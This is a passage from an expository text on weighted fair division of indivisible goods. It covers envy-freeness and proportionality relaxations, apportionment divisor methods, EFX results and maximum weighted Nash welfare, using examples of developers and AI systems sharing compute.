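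### Ten machines and one large claimant

WEF1 can be very demanding when an agent with a small weight looks at one with a large weight. If P has weight 1 and another developer has weight 100, removing one machine from the larger bundle lowers its value per unit of weight by only 0.01. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore also define a weak form, WWEF1, under which it is also enough if agent i's envy would end once i received a copy of an item from j's bundle:

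vᵢ(Aᵢ without any change)/wᵢ ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ without g)/wⱼ, or vᵢ(Aᵢ with a copy of g)/wᵢ ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ)/wⱼ.

Removing an item from the envied agent's bundle reduces weighted envy more than copying it into the envious agent's bundle when the envied agent has the smaller weight, and less when the envious agent does. WWEF1 matters mainly because allocations that maximize weighted Nash welfare satisfy it but can violate WEF1.

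Proportionality has its own relaxation. WPROP1, which Aziz, Moulin and Sandomirskiy introduced in 2020, requires that each agent could reach its proportional share by adding one item from outside its bundle:

vᵢ(Aᵢ with g) ≥ (wᵢ/W) · vᵢ(M) for some item g outside Aᵢ.

Envy-freeness up to one item implies proportionality up to one item when weights are equal, but WEF1 does not imply WPROP1, and sometimes no allocation satisfies both. Suppose nine developers with weight 1 and one with weight 100 share ten identical machines. WEF1 requires giving each developer one machine, while WPROP1 requires giving the developer with weight 100 at least nine.

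Under WEF1, every developer must get exactly one machine. If a small developer got none, another developer would have at least two, and removing one would still leave at least one. The developer with none would therefore still have weighted envy, however large the other's weight.

The large developer's proportional share is 100/109 of ten machines, or about 9.17. WPROP1 allows it to fall short by one machine, so it needs at least 8.17, which means nine whole machines. Each small developer's share is only 0.09 of a machine, so it can be left with none. WEF1 gives the large developer just one machine, so no allocation satisfies both WEF1 and WPROP1. WWEF1 allows either outcome, so it can't be used to choose between them.

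WEF1 looks worse here because, if the weights reflect payments, a developer that paid for more than nine tenths of the cluster would get a tenth of it. But the nine small developers could also reasonably object to WPROP1, since it allows the operator to take their money and give them nothing.

The conflict is sharp because there are few machines relative to the number of small claimants. With 109 machines, the same picking sequence gives the large developer 100 and each small one a single machine, which is exactly proportional. An operator with only ten machines can come close to proportionality by allocating hours. Ten machines offer 1,680 machine-hours in a week, and the large developer's proportional share is about 1,541. The picking sequence gives it 1,536 hours and each small developer 16. If the operator instead assigned whole machines for the week, WEF1 would give every developer 168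 hours.

Exact fairness becomes easier to achieve as the number of items grows. *Asymptotic Analysis of Weighted Fair Division* (2025) examines two agents who assign random values to items. As the ratio between their weights increases, an exact WEF allocation is likely to exist if the number of items grows faster than the square root of that ratio, and unlikely if it grows more slowly. For a ratio of 100, the square root is only 10, so even very unequal weights need not require an enormous number of items.

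### A dial between small and large claimants

WEF1 forgives an item by subtracting it from the other agent's bundle, and WPROP1 does so by adding it to the agent's own. Chakraborty, Segal-Halevi and Suksompong (2021), in *Weighted Fairness Notions for Indivisible Items Revisited*, combine the two. Their condition WEF(x, y) subtracts a fraction x of an item's value from the other bundle and adds a fraction y of it to the agent's own:

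(vᵢ(Aᵢ) + y · vᵢ(g))/wᵢ ≥ (vᵢ(Aⱼ) − x · vᵢ(g))/wⱼ for some item g in Aⱼ.

WEF is the case x = y = 0, and WEF1 is WEF(1, 0). x and y have to add up to at least 1, because otherwise no allocation works for two equal agents and one valuable item. The interesting cases are therefore WEF(x, 1 − x), with x from 0 to 1. If all weights are equal, the choice of x makes no difference.

When weights are unequal, the choice of x affects whether small or large claimants have stronger grounds for complaint. Subtracting an item from a heavy rival's bundle barely changes its value per unit of weight, so small claimants have strong grounds at x = 1. Adding an item to a heavy claimant's own bundle also changes little, so large claimants have the stronger grounds at x = 0. WEF(x, y) always implies the matching proportionality condition, WPROP(x, y). WEF1 corresponds to x = 1, but WPROP1 is WPROP(0, 1), which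 explains the puzzle about the two notions.

Every setting has its own picking sequence. Each turn goes to the agent with the smallest value of

(tᵢ + 1 − x)/wᵢ.

To see why this works, suppose j has just made its tⱼ-th pick. Before that pick, j's ratio was (tⱼ − x)/wⱼ, which was no larger than i's. If all items are identical and worth 1, this comparison is the inequality in WEF(x, 1 − x). A version of the bucket argument covers non-identical items.

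These sequences have long had a political use. Dividing a parliament's seats among states in proportion to population is a problem of weighted fair division with identical items. The divisor methods award seats one at a time, each to the state with the largest population after dividing by a number that depends on the seats it already has. For a state with t seats, Adams' method divides by t, Webster's by t + 1/2 and Jefferson's by t + 1, which correspond to x = 1, x = 1/2 and x = 0. They produce quite different divisions:

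| Rule | Ten machines, weights 1, 2, 4 | Three machines, weights 4, 1, 1 | Ten machines, nine weights of 1 and one of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact shares | 1.4, 2.9, 5.7 | 2, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.09 each and 9.17 |
| Adams (x = 1) | 2, 3, 5 | 1, 1, 1 | one each |
| Webster (x = 1/2) | 1, 3, 6 | 2, 1, 0 | all ten to the large developer |
| Jefferson (x = 0) | 1, 3, 6 | 3, 0, 0 | all ten to the large developer |

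The last column shows that the large developer's allocation does not shrink evenly as x rises, so an operator cannot assume that a middle value of x will give an allocation midway between the extremes. The large developer gets all ten machines for any x below 10/11. It gets five at x = 0.95 and drops to one only when x is very close to 1.

It also cannot satisfy two settings at once. Suppose two developers with weights 1 and 20 share ten identical machines, so the small developer's proportional share is about 0.48 of a machine. At x = 0.7, the small developer must get a machine. With none, its side of the inequality is 0.3, while the large developer's ten machines count for (10 − 0.7)/20, or 0.465. At x = 0.3, the small developer must get nothing. If it had one machine, the large developer's remaining nine would count for (9 + 0.7)/20, or 0.485, against 0.7 for the small developer's one.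 Roughly, a small claimant's fractional share is rounded up to a whole machine once it exceeds 1 − x. That threshold is 0.3 in the first case and 0.7 in the second, and 0.48 lies between them. Chakraborty, Segal-Halevi and Suksompong proved that every pair of different settings conflicts in some instance, even under the weaker proportionality conditions.

A setting of x can be tested by whether it gives each agent its exact share, rounded either down or up. With identical items, only x = 0 guarantees everyone at least the rounded-down share, and only x = 1 guarantees that nobody gets more than the rounded-up share. For weights 4, 1 and 1, Adams' method gives the largest developer one machine fewer than the test allows, and Jefferson's method gives it one more.

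The same paper proposes another rule, the weighted egalitarian rule, which meets both rounding limits. It takes the fraction of the total value each agent receives and subtracts the fraction that agent is due. It then makes the smallest of these differences as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. For weights 4, 1 and 1, it gives two machines to the largest developer and one to one of the others. But in the ten-developer case it gives all ten machines to the large developer. This leaves each small developer 0.9 percentage points short of its due, whereas giving one of them a machine would leave the large developer 1.7 points short. A rule can therefore meet both rounding limits and still leave small claimants with nothing.

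The choice depends on what the machines are for. If developers can do nothing without at least one machine and the operator has promised everyone access, Adams' method is suitable. If developers bought shares of a cluster as an investment, Webster's method is easier to defend, since it is the only divisor method that favours neither small nor large claimants under several definitions of bias. Agents can also gain by splitting into smaller accounts under Adams' method and by merging under Jefferson's, which gives an operator that cannot verify its customers' identities a further reason to avoid both methods. Under any of these sequences, adding a machine never makes anyone worse off.

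### When one item satisfies an agent

The guarantees so far depend on additive valuations. Suppose P and Q have weights 1 and 2 and share six licences to the same software. P values each licence at 1. Q needs only one, so it values any non-empty bundle at 1.

If P gets two or more licences, Q's value per unit of weight is at most 1/2. Q still values P's bundle at 1 after one licence is removed, and P's weight is 1, so Q's weighted envy remains. If P gets at most one licence, Q gets at least five. Removing one leaves Q with at least four, which P values at 2 or more per unit of Q's weight, while P has at most 1. So no WEF1 allocation exists. With more licences, WWEF1 also fails, as does any version that disregards a fixed number of items.

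Unequal weights cause this. The envy-cycle method gives envy-freeness up to one item when weights are equal, even if valuations are not additive. But under unequal weights, Q can have everything it wants and still count as envious, because its value cannot rise in proportion to its weight.

The obvious fix is to disregard Q's envy. Suksompong describes a way to do this, by Montanari and colleagues, in which an agent does not envy another if receiving all of the other's items would not increase its own value. Q then does not envy P, and P can take five licences. A second fix compares an agent's value for its own bundle with the value that the other bundle would add. Q already has a licence, so P's licences would add nothing.

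The second repair works whenever valuations are submodular, meaning that an item never adds more value to a bundle than it would to a part of that bundle. This covers overlapping datasets and spare licences, but not linked machines that are useful only together, where the eighth machine may add more value than the first seven combined.

### Envy-freeness up to any item

WEF1 lets us remove the most valuable item from the envied bundle, which can hide a large inequality. If one developer gets a rack of new machines and a spare cable, and another gets only a cable, forgiving the rack makes the division look fair. Weighted envy-freeness up to any item (WEFX) requires envy to end whichever item we remove, so that the spare cable counts too:

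vᵢ(Aᵢ)/wᵢ ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ without g)/wⱼ for every item g in Aⱼ.

No allocation may satisfy this, even with two agents and additive valuations. In Suksompong's example, the agents have weights 3 and 4 and value four items as follows:

| Agent | Weight | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The second agent values only items 3 and 4. If it gets neither, its bundle is worth nothing to it, and the first agent's bundle still contains one of them after the other is removed. If it gets both, the first agent's own bundle is worth at most 2 to the first agent, or 0.67 per unit of weight. The second agent's bundle is still worth at least 3 to the first agent after either item is removed, or 0.75 per unit of weight.

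The only remaining option is to give each agent one of these items. In the second agent's valuation, it then has 1/4 per unit of weight and the first agent has 1/3, which is acceptable to the second agent only if the first has no other item that we could remove instead. So items 1 and 2 must go to the second agent. But then the first agent values its own bundle at 3, or 1 per unit of weight, and the second agent's bundle at 5. Removing item 1, which is worthless to the first agent, still leaves the second agent with 5/4 per unit, so every division fails. Replacing each zero with 0.01 does not change the result.

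*Almost Envy-Free Allocations of Indivisible Goods or Chores with Entitlements* (Hajiaghayi, Springer and Yami, 2023) includes a two-agent instance in which no allocation gives each agent more than about 78.6% of what WEFX requires.

They also proved that a WEFX allocation always exists for two agents with weights 1 and W, where W is a whole number. The heavier agent divides the items into W + 1 bundles, each time adding the best remaining item to the least valuable bundle. The lighter agent takes its favourite bundle, and the heavier agent keeps the other W. The lighter agent values its bundle at least as much as the average of the others, so it has no weighted envy. The heavier agent divided the items evenly enough that it values each bundle it keeps at least as much as the lighter agent's bundle minus any single item. This method works for weights 1 and 4 but not for 3 and 4, because neither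 3 nor 4 is a whole multiple of the other. *Understanding EFX Allocations* (2025) adds that if every item is worth either 0 or 1 to each agent, some allocation is both WEFX and Pareto optimal, for any number of agents and any weights.

Part of the difficulty remains even when all weights are equal. WEFX then becomes EFX, and whether an EFX allocation always exists was one of the best-known open questions in fair division. In 2026, a group led by Akrami showed that one does not always exist if valuations need not be additive. They found the first counterexample, with three agents and eight items, by using a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to satisfy a large set of logical conditions. *Counterexamples to EFX for Submodular and Subadditive Valuations* (Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) describes that example as three large tables ranking every possible bundle, and replaces it with one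 that a person can check.

*EFX Need Not Exist* (Akrami, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2026) explains how such an instance works. There are two items of each of the types A, B and C, and single items x and y. Agents a, b and c each have their own type but otherwise have the same preferences. An agent first judges a bundle by its best pair of items. The agent's favourite pair is y and an item of its own type, followed by one item from each of the other two types, then x and an item of its own type.

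Apart from relabelling, only one division is EFX under these preferences. It gives agent a an A and y; agent b a B, both Cs and x; and agent c an A and a B. The construction then makes a B, a C and x together more valuable to agent a than any pair, and changes the other agents' preferences in the same way. Agent a now envies agent b even after a C is removed from b's bundle, so this division is no longer EFX. The rest of the proof shows that the change creates no new EFX division.

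The counterexample works even when each item simply covers certain features and a bundle is worth the total weight of the features it covers. Datasets with overlapping contents can have this structure. In one such instance, no allocation gives every agent more than about 95.8% of what EFX requires. The counterexample's eight items are the fewest possible for three agents, because Akrami and colleagues proved that an EFX allocation always exists with seven or fewer.

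For additive valuations, an EFX allocation always exists for three agents, but whether one always exists for four or more was still an open question in November 2026. *EFX Exists for Three Agents with One General Valuation* (Alkassar, Ashuri and colleagues, 2026) lists the known cases, which include four agents with up to nine items, and any number of agents with at most three different valuations between them. An operator whose customers have equal entitlements and additive valuations may therefore be able to offer EFX, but one whose customers have unequal entitlements cannot promise WEFX, even if it has only two customers.

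### Machines that come with duties, and other open problems

Suksompong's January 2025 review lists eight open problems, at least one of which now has an answer. That problem is whether WEF1 can always be satisfied when some items are goods and others are chores, meaning items an agent would rather not have. Shared clusters often involve both, because the partners have to divide the servers and the work of maintaining them. One partner may also welcome a task that another dislikes.

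For chores, WEF1 lets us remove an item from the envious agent's own bundle. When there are both goods and chores, removing either a good from the other agent's bundle or a chore from the envious agent's own may eliminate the envy. In September 2026, two papers independently proved that a WEF1 allocation of such mixed items always exists for additive valuations and any weights, and gave efficient methods for finding one: Teh (2026), in *Weighted Fair Division of Indivisible Mixed Manna*, and Lin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Almost Envy-Freeness for Additive Mixed Manna with Entitlements*.

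Running one picking sequence for goods and another for chores does not guarantee WEF1, because an agent may need to remove one item of each kind to eliminate its envy. Both proofs therefore start by bundling chores with goods, such as a maintenance task with a server, as long as at least one agent still wants the package. The bundling stops when every remaining chore is too unpleasant to add to any package. Picking sequences then help to distribute the packages and the remaining chores. The delicate step is ensuring that removing a single item can reduce envy as much as removing a whole package, since WEF1 allows the removal of only one item.

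The same weight applies to both kinds of item, so a participant entitled to more of the servers also takes on more of the maintenance. This suits partners who own a cluster together, but it works much less well when weights are based on need, because a developer that urgently needs machines may be least able to maintain them.

Requiring WEF1 can also greatly reduce total value here. Teh constructs cases with two equally entitled agents in which the best WEF1 allocation achieves an arbitrarily small fraction of the total value otherwise possible. WEF1 is also not always compatible with fractional Pareto optimality, a stricter standard under which no improvement would be possible even if the items could be split. Lin and colleagues show that the two are compatible if the test for envy allows one item to be moved between the two bundles, rather than only removed from one of them.

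Another of the eight problems asks whether WEF(x, 1 − x) is always compatible with Pareto optimality when x is below 1. Barman and Verma (2025), in *Introspectively Envy-Free and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Mixed Manna*, state a close but weaker result for x = 0. They say there is always a fractionally Pareto optimal allocation in which each agent could end all its weighted envy by adding one item to its own bundle or removing one from it. The added item can come from anyone's bundle, whereas WEF(0, 1) requires it to come from the envied agent's, so the problem appears to remain open. Whether two agents can always get some fixed fraction of what WEFX requires also seems to be open.

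## Maximum weighted Nash welfare

A picking sequence builds an allocation turn by turn, without ever comparing the result with other possible results. Maximum weighted Nash welfare (MWNW) makes that comparison directly. It gives every possible allocation a score and selects the one with the highest:

v₁(A₁)^w₁ × v₂(A₂)^w₂ × … × vₙ(Aₙ)^wₙ.

With equal weights, the rule amounts to maximizing the plain product of the agents' values, an idea from John Nash's 1950 work on bargaining. An allocation scores zero if any agent gets nothing it values. When every allocation scores zero, the rule first maximizes the number of agents who get something they value, then maximizes the product for those agents.

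The weights have to go in the exponents because the obvious alternatives fail. Multiplying each system's value by its weight would change every allocation's score by the same factor, so the weights would have no effect. Maximizing the sum of the weighted values would give R all 70 identical node-hours, since each hour adds 4 to the sum if R gets it and at most 2 if any other system does.

Using the weights as exponents gives the proportional split. Maximizing the product is the same as maximizing its logarithm, w₁ ln v₁(A₁) + … + wₙ ln vₙ(Aₙ). If agent i has xᵢ hours, extra time raises this sum at the rate wᵢ/xᵢ. At the best split, this rate is the same for every agent, since otherwise moving time from an agent with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would increase the sum. The rates are equal when P has 10 hours, Q 20 and R 40.

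The rule therefore compares percentage changes. A small percentage gain for R counts as much as a percentage gain four times as large for P. *Santa Claus and Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Subadditive Valuations* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying one agent's values by a constant leaves the ranking of allocations unchanged. So one AI system can report its values in completed tasks and another in dollars of revenue, without the exchange rate an operator would need to maximize the sum of values.

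### Weights as budgets

Suppose two AI systems, A with weight 1 and B with weight 2, share a week of training time and a week of inference time (time spent running a finished model), both divisible. A values all the training time at 3 and all the inference time at 1, while B values each at 1.

Since A cares more about training and B is indifferent, B should get all the inference time. If A gets a fraction t of the training time, the score is 3t × (2 − t)². This is highest at t = 2/3, so B gets the remaining third. The bundles are then worth:

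| | To A | To B |
|---|---|---|
| A's bundle | 2 | 2/3 |
| B's bundle | 2 | 4/3 |
| Everything | 4 | 2 |

The allocation satisfies WPROP, which requires A to get at least 4/3, a third of 4, and B to get at least 4/3, two thirds of 2. It also satisfies WEF. A values its own share at 2 per unit of its weight and B's share at 1 per unit of B's weight. B values both shares at 2/3 per unit of their owner's weight.

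A market would produce the same division if A had a budget of 1/3, B had a budget of 2/3, and the full supply of each kind of time cost 1/2. A gets three times as much value per dollar from training as from the other kind, so it spends its whole budget on two thirds of the training time. B values both kinds equally, and its budget is exactly enough to buy the rest.

This works for any number of agents with additive valuations and divisible resources. At the best allocation, set the price of each resource to the rate at which a little more of it would raise the logarithm of the score. For a resource g that agent i holds, this price is

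wᵢ · vᵢ(g)/vᵢ(Aᵢ).

These prices add up to wᵢ over everything agent i holds, so each agent spends a budget equal to its weight. No agent could get more value per dollar by buying something else, because that resource would then raise the score more if that agent held it. *Market equilibria for homothetic, quasi-concave utilities and economies of scale in production* (Jain, Vazirani and Ye) credits the underlying optimization problem to Eisenberg and Gale, who published it in 1959.

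WEF follows because agent j's bundle costs wⱼ and agent i cannot get more value per dollar from that bundle than from its own. So vᵢ(Aⱼ)/wⱼ is at most vᵢ(Aᵢ)/wᵢ, which is the definition of WEF. WEF in turn implies WPROP. Mehta sets this as a problem for students in *CFD Exercises*.

Other divisions can also meet these guarantees, so choosing MWNW takes a further argument. If both kinds of time were split in proportion to the weights, each system would have a value of 4/3. MWNW raises A to 2 and leaves B at 4/3, so A gets the entire gain from specializing. Giving A only 60% of the training time would leave A with 1.8 and B with 1.4. That division is also WEF, WPROP and Pareto optimal, and B would prefer it.

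### Weights as numbers of bargainers

Nash's theory of bargaining asks what two parties should agree on, given the outcomes open to them and what each would get if talks failed. Nash imposed four conditions: the parties waste nothing, the rule treats identical parties identically, the units of utility don't matter, and removing options that the parties did not choose leaves the outcome unchanged (independence of irrelevant alternatives). The only rule that meets all four maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement outcome.

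Harsanyi and Selten proposed weighted versions in 1972. *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining* (Kalai, 1977) characterized the rules that remain without the condition about identical parties. It showed that these weighted rules are exactly what Nash's original rule produces when the two sides consist of different numbers of identical bargainers. If R has four members who all benefit equally from R's bundle, its value appears four times in the product, which raises it to the fourth power. The result is the same if the members divide the bundle evenly, because dividing R's value by four changes every allocation's score by the same factor. Weighting therefore suits claims based on how many people an agent represents.

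A later result connects the rule to WPROP. Anbarci and Sun (2012), in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, replaced most of Nash's conditions with a guarantee based on a lottery. One party is drawn at random, with probability equal to its fraction of the total weight, and imposes its favourite outcome. The rule must give each party at least the value it would expect from this lottery. If failed talks leave both with nothing, the winner takes everything, so each party's expected value is its fraction of the total weight times the value of the whole. The guarantee is then the same as WPROP when the resource is divisible. Anbarci and Sun proved that the weighted Nash rule is the only two-party rule that satisfies this guarantee and independence of irrelevant alternatives in every bargaining problem.

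The example of A and B shows why. If A valued inference time at 3 as well, everything would be worth 6 to A and 2 to B, so WPROP would require at least 2 for A and 4/3 for B. Both systems would be indifferent between the two kinds of time, and meeting both minimums would use up all of it, so the outcome would have to be 2 and 4/3. Every pair of values possible in the original problem is also possible in this larger one, and 2 and 4/3 is possible in both. By independence, it must be the outcome in the original problem too, which rules out 1.8 and 1.4.

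B can reject that last step. A gets a third of its best possible outcome in the larger problem, but half in the original one. Someone who thinks a party's best possible outcome should affect its share will not accept that the lost options were irrelevant. The case for MWNW over other fair and efficient divisions is only as strong as this condition.

In the bargaining literature, weights can also reflect bargaining power, which is a less attractive basis for dividing resources. Anbarci and Sun describe models in which the weights emerge from the negotiation. In one, they depend on how patient the parties are, and in another on how likely each is to make the next offer. A more patient developer would get more compute under such weights, though its patience doesn't entitle it to more. An operator that wants to honour claims can use the formula without accepting this interpretation, by basing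 the weights on payments or numbers of users.

Bargaining theory also shows that the rule's split depends on which outcome counts as zero utility for each agent. If P owns machines that already give it 10 hours and includes those hours in its reported value, MWNW splits the shared 70 hours so that P has a seventh of all 80. P then gets only 1.4 of the shared hours, while Q gets 22.9 and R gets 45.7. If the operator counts only gains over what each developer would have without the cluster, as Nash did, the split returns to 10, 20 and 40 hours.

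A market with budgets of 1, 2 and 4 also gives 10, 20 and 40, whatever P owns elsewhere. Garg, Tao and Végh (2024) explain that market equilibrium and MWNW coincide when utilities are concave and homogeneous. Homogeneous roughly means that scaling a bundle scales its value in a fixed way. P's total does not meet this condition because it includes 10 hours of P's own, so doubling P's shared hours does not double the total. Agents can therefore report utilities in any units, but the operator has to decide whether zero means no shared hours or no hours at all.

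### Whole machines

The market argument does not extend to whole units, because an equilibrium may not exist. If two developers with equal budgets want the same machine, any price one can afford, the other can too, so no price leaves exactly one buyer. MWNW still selects an allocation, but it loses some of its guarantees.

Suppose two developers with weights 1 and 4 share seven identical machines. The weighted Nash product is 1 × 6⁴ = 1,296 if they get one and six machines respectively, and 2 × 5⁴ = 1,250 if they get two and five. Under MWNW, the smaller developer therefore gets one machine and the larger gets six. This violates WEF1, since the smaller developer has 1 machine per unit of weight and the larger would have 5/4 even after losing one.

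Chakraborty and colleagues proved that, for any fixed number of machines the envy test lets us remove, the rule still fails the test in some instance with two developers and identical machines. If the developers have weights of 1 and 24 and share 36 machines, for example, the rule gives the smaller developer one machine and the larger 35. The smaller developer still has weighted envy after ten of the 35 are removed.

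This is less serious than it sounds, because the smaller developer's exact share is 1.4 machines in the first case and 1.44 in the second. The nearest whole number is one in both cases, while WEF1 rounds the share up to two.

With identical machines, the operator can find the MWNW allocation by handing them out one at a time, always to the developer for whom the next machine adds most to the logarithm of the score. For a developer with t machines, the next one adds w · ln((t + 1)/t). This is a divisor method, like those for dividing parliamentary seats. It divides each weight by about 1.44 when t is 1, by 2.47 when t is 2 and by 3.48 when t is 3. Webster's method divides by 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, so the two usually agree. The difference is at t = 0, where a first machine adds an infinite amount. Everyone therefore gets one machine before anyone gets a second, as under Adams' method:

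| Rule | Seven machines, weights 1, 4 | Ten machines, weights 1, 2, 4 | Three machines, weights 4, 1, 1 | Ten machines, nine weights of 1 and one of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact shares | 1.4, 5.6 | 1.4, 2.9, 5.7 | 2, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.09 each and 9.17 |
| Adams | 2, 5 | 2, 3, 5 | 1, 1, 1 | one each |
| Webster | 1, 6 | 1, 3, 6 | 2, 1, 0 | all ten to the large developer |
| MWNW | 1, 6 | 1, 3, 6 | 1, 1, 1 | one each |

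MWNW can thus give too little to small and large claimants alike. It violates WEF1 in the first column of results and WPROP1 in the last, where WPROP1 entitles the large developer to at least nine machines. In their later paper, Chakraborty and colleagues proved that for every x from 0 to 1, the rule sometimes violates even the proportionality condition WPROP(x, 1 − x).

Two guarantees still hold for additive valuations. MWNW is always Pareto optimal, because any allocation that helped someone and hurt nobody would score higher. In the earlier example of two developers and two machines, a picking sequence could give the first developer a machine that only the second especially wanted, a waste that MWNW avoids.

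The rule also satisfies WWEF1, the weak version of WEF1. The proof asks what would happen if one item g moved from agent j to agent i. When everyone values every item, the score changes by the factor

(1 + vᵢ(g)/vᵢ(Aᵢ))^wᵢ × (1 − vⱼ(g)/vⱼ(Aⱼ))^wⱼ.

We choose the item g in j's bundle that minimizes j's loss relative to i's gain. Its fraction of the bundle's value is no larger for j than for i, so we can replace j's fraction with i's, vᵢ(g)/vᵢ(Aⱼ), without overstating the factor.

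The last step uses Bernoulli's inequality, which says that (1 + z)^r is at least 1 + rz when r is at least 1 and z at least −1. If i has the larger weight, applying it to the first bracket shows that the move raises the score whenever

vᵢ(Aᵢ)/wᵢ < vᵢ(Aⱼ without g)/wⱼ.

If j has the larger weight, applying it to the second bracket shows the same whenever

vᵢ(Aᵢ with a copy of g)/wᵢ < vᵢ(Aⱼ)/wⱼ.

Neither of the two inequalities can hold at an allocation that already has the highest score. They correspond to the two halves of WWEF1. An agent's envy toward anyone with an equal or smaller weight therefore stays within the WEF1 limit, and only envy toward an agent with a larger weight can exceed it.

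With equal weights, the rule satisfies ordinary envy-freeness up to one item. Caragiannis and colleagues, who proved this, called the unweighted rule the "ultimate solution" for dividing indivisible goods, as Suksompong and Teh (2022) recall in *On Maximum Weighted Nash Welfare for Binary Valuations*, but that description fits the weighted rule less well.

### When the largest claimant gets the worst machine

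*Fair-Share Allocations for Agents with Arbitrary Entitlements* (Babaioff, Ezra and Feige, 2021) raises the most serious objection. In its example, three agents share three items, two of which are worth 1 to every agent. The third item is worth nothing to the first two agents and a little to the third agent.

Suppose the good items are two modern machines and the poor one is an old workstation, which is useless to P and Q but worth 0.1 to R. All three developers get something of value only if P and Q take the modern machines and R takes the workstation. If P and Q each have weight 1 and R has weight 4, this allocation scores 0.1⁴, or 0.0001. Every allocation that gives R a modern machine leaves P or Q with nothing of value and so scores zero. Raising R's weight to 100 lowers the winning score to 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is still more than zero, so R gets the workstation however much it paid.

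The allocation satisfies WEF1, because each developer has one item and removing it leaves nothing to envy, but it violates WPROP1. R values all the items together at 2.1, and its weight of 4 entitles it to two thirds of that, or 1.4. Adding a modern machine to its workstation would bring it to only 1.1.

The outcome would be defensible if the operator had promised everybody some usable compute, since no other allocation would keep that promise. But the rule doesn't take such promises into account, and a tiny change in one developer's valuation can change its result. If Q could get a value of 0.001 from the workstation, giving it to Q and the modern machines to P and R would score 0.001. That is ten times the score of the original allocation, so R would now get a modern machine. The most entitled developer's outcome should not depend on whether a minor one finds an old workstation useless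 or almost useless. Few developers could measure the difference, and Q would have a reason to hide it.

This problem goes away when the operator can divide the machines' time. The two modern machines provide 336 hours a week. With weights 1, 1 and 4, and with the workstation still worth a tenth of a modern machine to R, MWNW gives P and Q 58.8 hours each and gives R 218.4 hours and the workstation. R no longer has to give up a whole machine to keep P's and Q's utilities above zero.

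Having more machines also helps, though more slowly. Consider again the nine developers with weight 1 and the one with weight 100:

| Identical machines | Large developer's exact share | Large developer under MWNW |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 1 |
| 20 | 18.3 | 11 |
| 50 | 45.9 | 41 |
| 109 | 100 | 100 |

The example therefore rules out applying MWNW automatically to a handful of valuable items, especially when there are about as many agents as items, but it does not rule out using MWNW for hours, tokens or large numbers of machines. Babaioff and colleagues respond by giving each agent a guaranteed minimum that depends only on its own weight and valuation.

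Another response is to use a finite penalty for leaving an agent with nothing. Suksompong describes a rule that replaces the logarithm with harmonic numbers, so that an agent's first useful item counts for 1, the second for 1/2, the third for 1/3 and so on, each multiplied by the agent's weight. The rule suits cases where each item adds either 0 or 1 to a bundle's value, and in those cases it offers better fairness guarantees than MWNW. But because the penalty is finite, small claimants can end up with nothing. With identical machines, the rule amounts to Jefferson's method, which gives all ten machines to the large developer.

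### Finding the allocation

When resources are divisible and valuations are additive, the optimization is convex, so an allocation that no small change can improve is the best one overall. Standard software can solve it quickly.

Finding the MWNW allocation is much harder when items must stay whole. Suppose two developers have equal weights and agree on what every machine is worth. The product of their values is largest when their bundles are as close to equal in value as possible. Anyone who can find the MWNW allocation can therefore determine whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum. That problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with its size.

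A small operator can still check every allocation. Ten different machines can be divided among three developers in 59,049 ways, which a computer can score almost instantly, but thirty machines can be divided in about 200 trillion ways.

Large instances call for approximation. The usual measure is the weighted geometric mean, which is the score after scaling the weights to add up to 1. A factor of 2 means that a method always achieves at least half of the best possible mean. The best known factors depend on the valuations:

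| Valuations | Equal weights | Any weights |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | very slightly below 1.445 | 1.445 |
| Submodular | 3.56 | 3.56 |
| Subadditive | a constant | grows as the weights become more unequal |

*A Note on Approximating Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Additive Valuations* (Feng and Li, 2024) gives the first method for additive valuations whose approximation factor does not get worse with more agents or more unequal weights. The factor is e^(1/e), about 1.445, which guarantees 69% of the highest possible weighted geometric mean of the agents' values. The method starts with a fractional plan that gives each agent a probability of receiving each possible bundle, while using no item more than once in total. For each agent, it sorts the item fractions from most to least valuable and cuts the list into groups that each add up to one item, except possibly the last. A random draw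 then gives the agent one item from each full group and at most one from the last.

For any two bundles that an agent might receive in this way, removing the best item from one leaves a bundle that is no better than the other, item by item. Feng and Li use this to show that the expected logarithm of each agent's value falls by at most 1/e compared with the plan. The weights add up to 1, so the weighted average of these losses is also at most 1/e, however unequal the weights are.

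That protection for each agent matters because the overall factor alone guarantees little to small claimants. With weights of 1, 2 and 4, the logarithm of P's value has a weight of only 1/7 in the logarithm of the mean. An allocation could therefore reach 69% of the best mean while giving P less than 8% of what it would get under MWNW, even if the others lost nothing. An approximately optimal allocation also may not satisfy WWEF1 or Pareto optimality, so an operator that advertises these guarantees has to check them for the allocation it uses.

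For equal weights, *A Better-than-e^(1/e) Approximation Algorithm* (Viswanathan, 2026) improved the factor for the first time in eight years. The gain is only about 10⁻⁸⁰, according to *Easier, but Not Easy* (2026), but it separates the equal-weight problem from the unequal-weight one. With unequal weights, the kind of fractional plan that Feng and Li use can overestimate the best achievable mean by a factor of e^(1/e), so comparing an allocation with that plan cannot prove a better factor.

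Even with equal weights, achieving an approximation factor below 1.069 is NP-hard. *Improved Hardness Results for Nash Social Welfare, Budgeted Allocation and GAP* (Viswanathan, 2026) raises this limit to 1.076, assuming the unique games conjecture, a widely used but unproven assumption about which problems are hard to approximate. The best factor a fast method can achieve for additive valuations therefore lies between about 1.07 and 1.445.

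For submodular valuations, such as those over overlapping datasets, Bei and colleagues reduced the factor from 233 to 3.56 in 2026. Subadditive valuations are more general, requiring only that two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values. Chen and colleagues proved in November 2026 that here the inequality of the weights itself makes approximation harder. With weights scaled to add up to 1, their factor is a constant times

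Γ(w) = (nw₁)^(w₁/2) × … × (nwₙ)^(wₙ/2).

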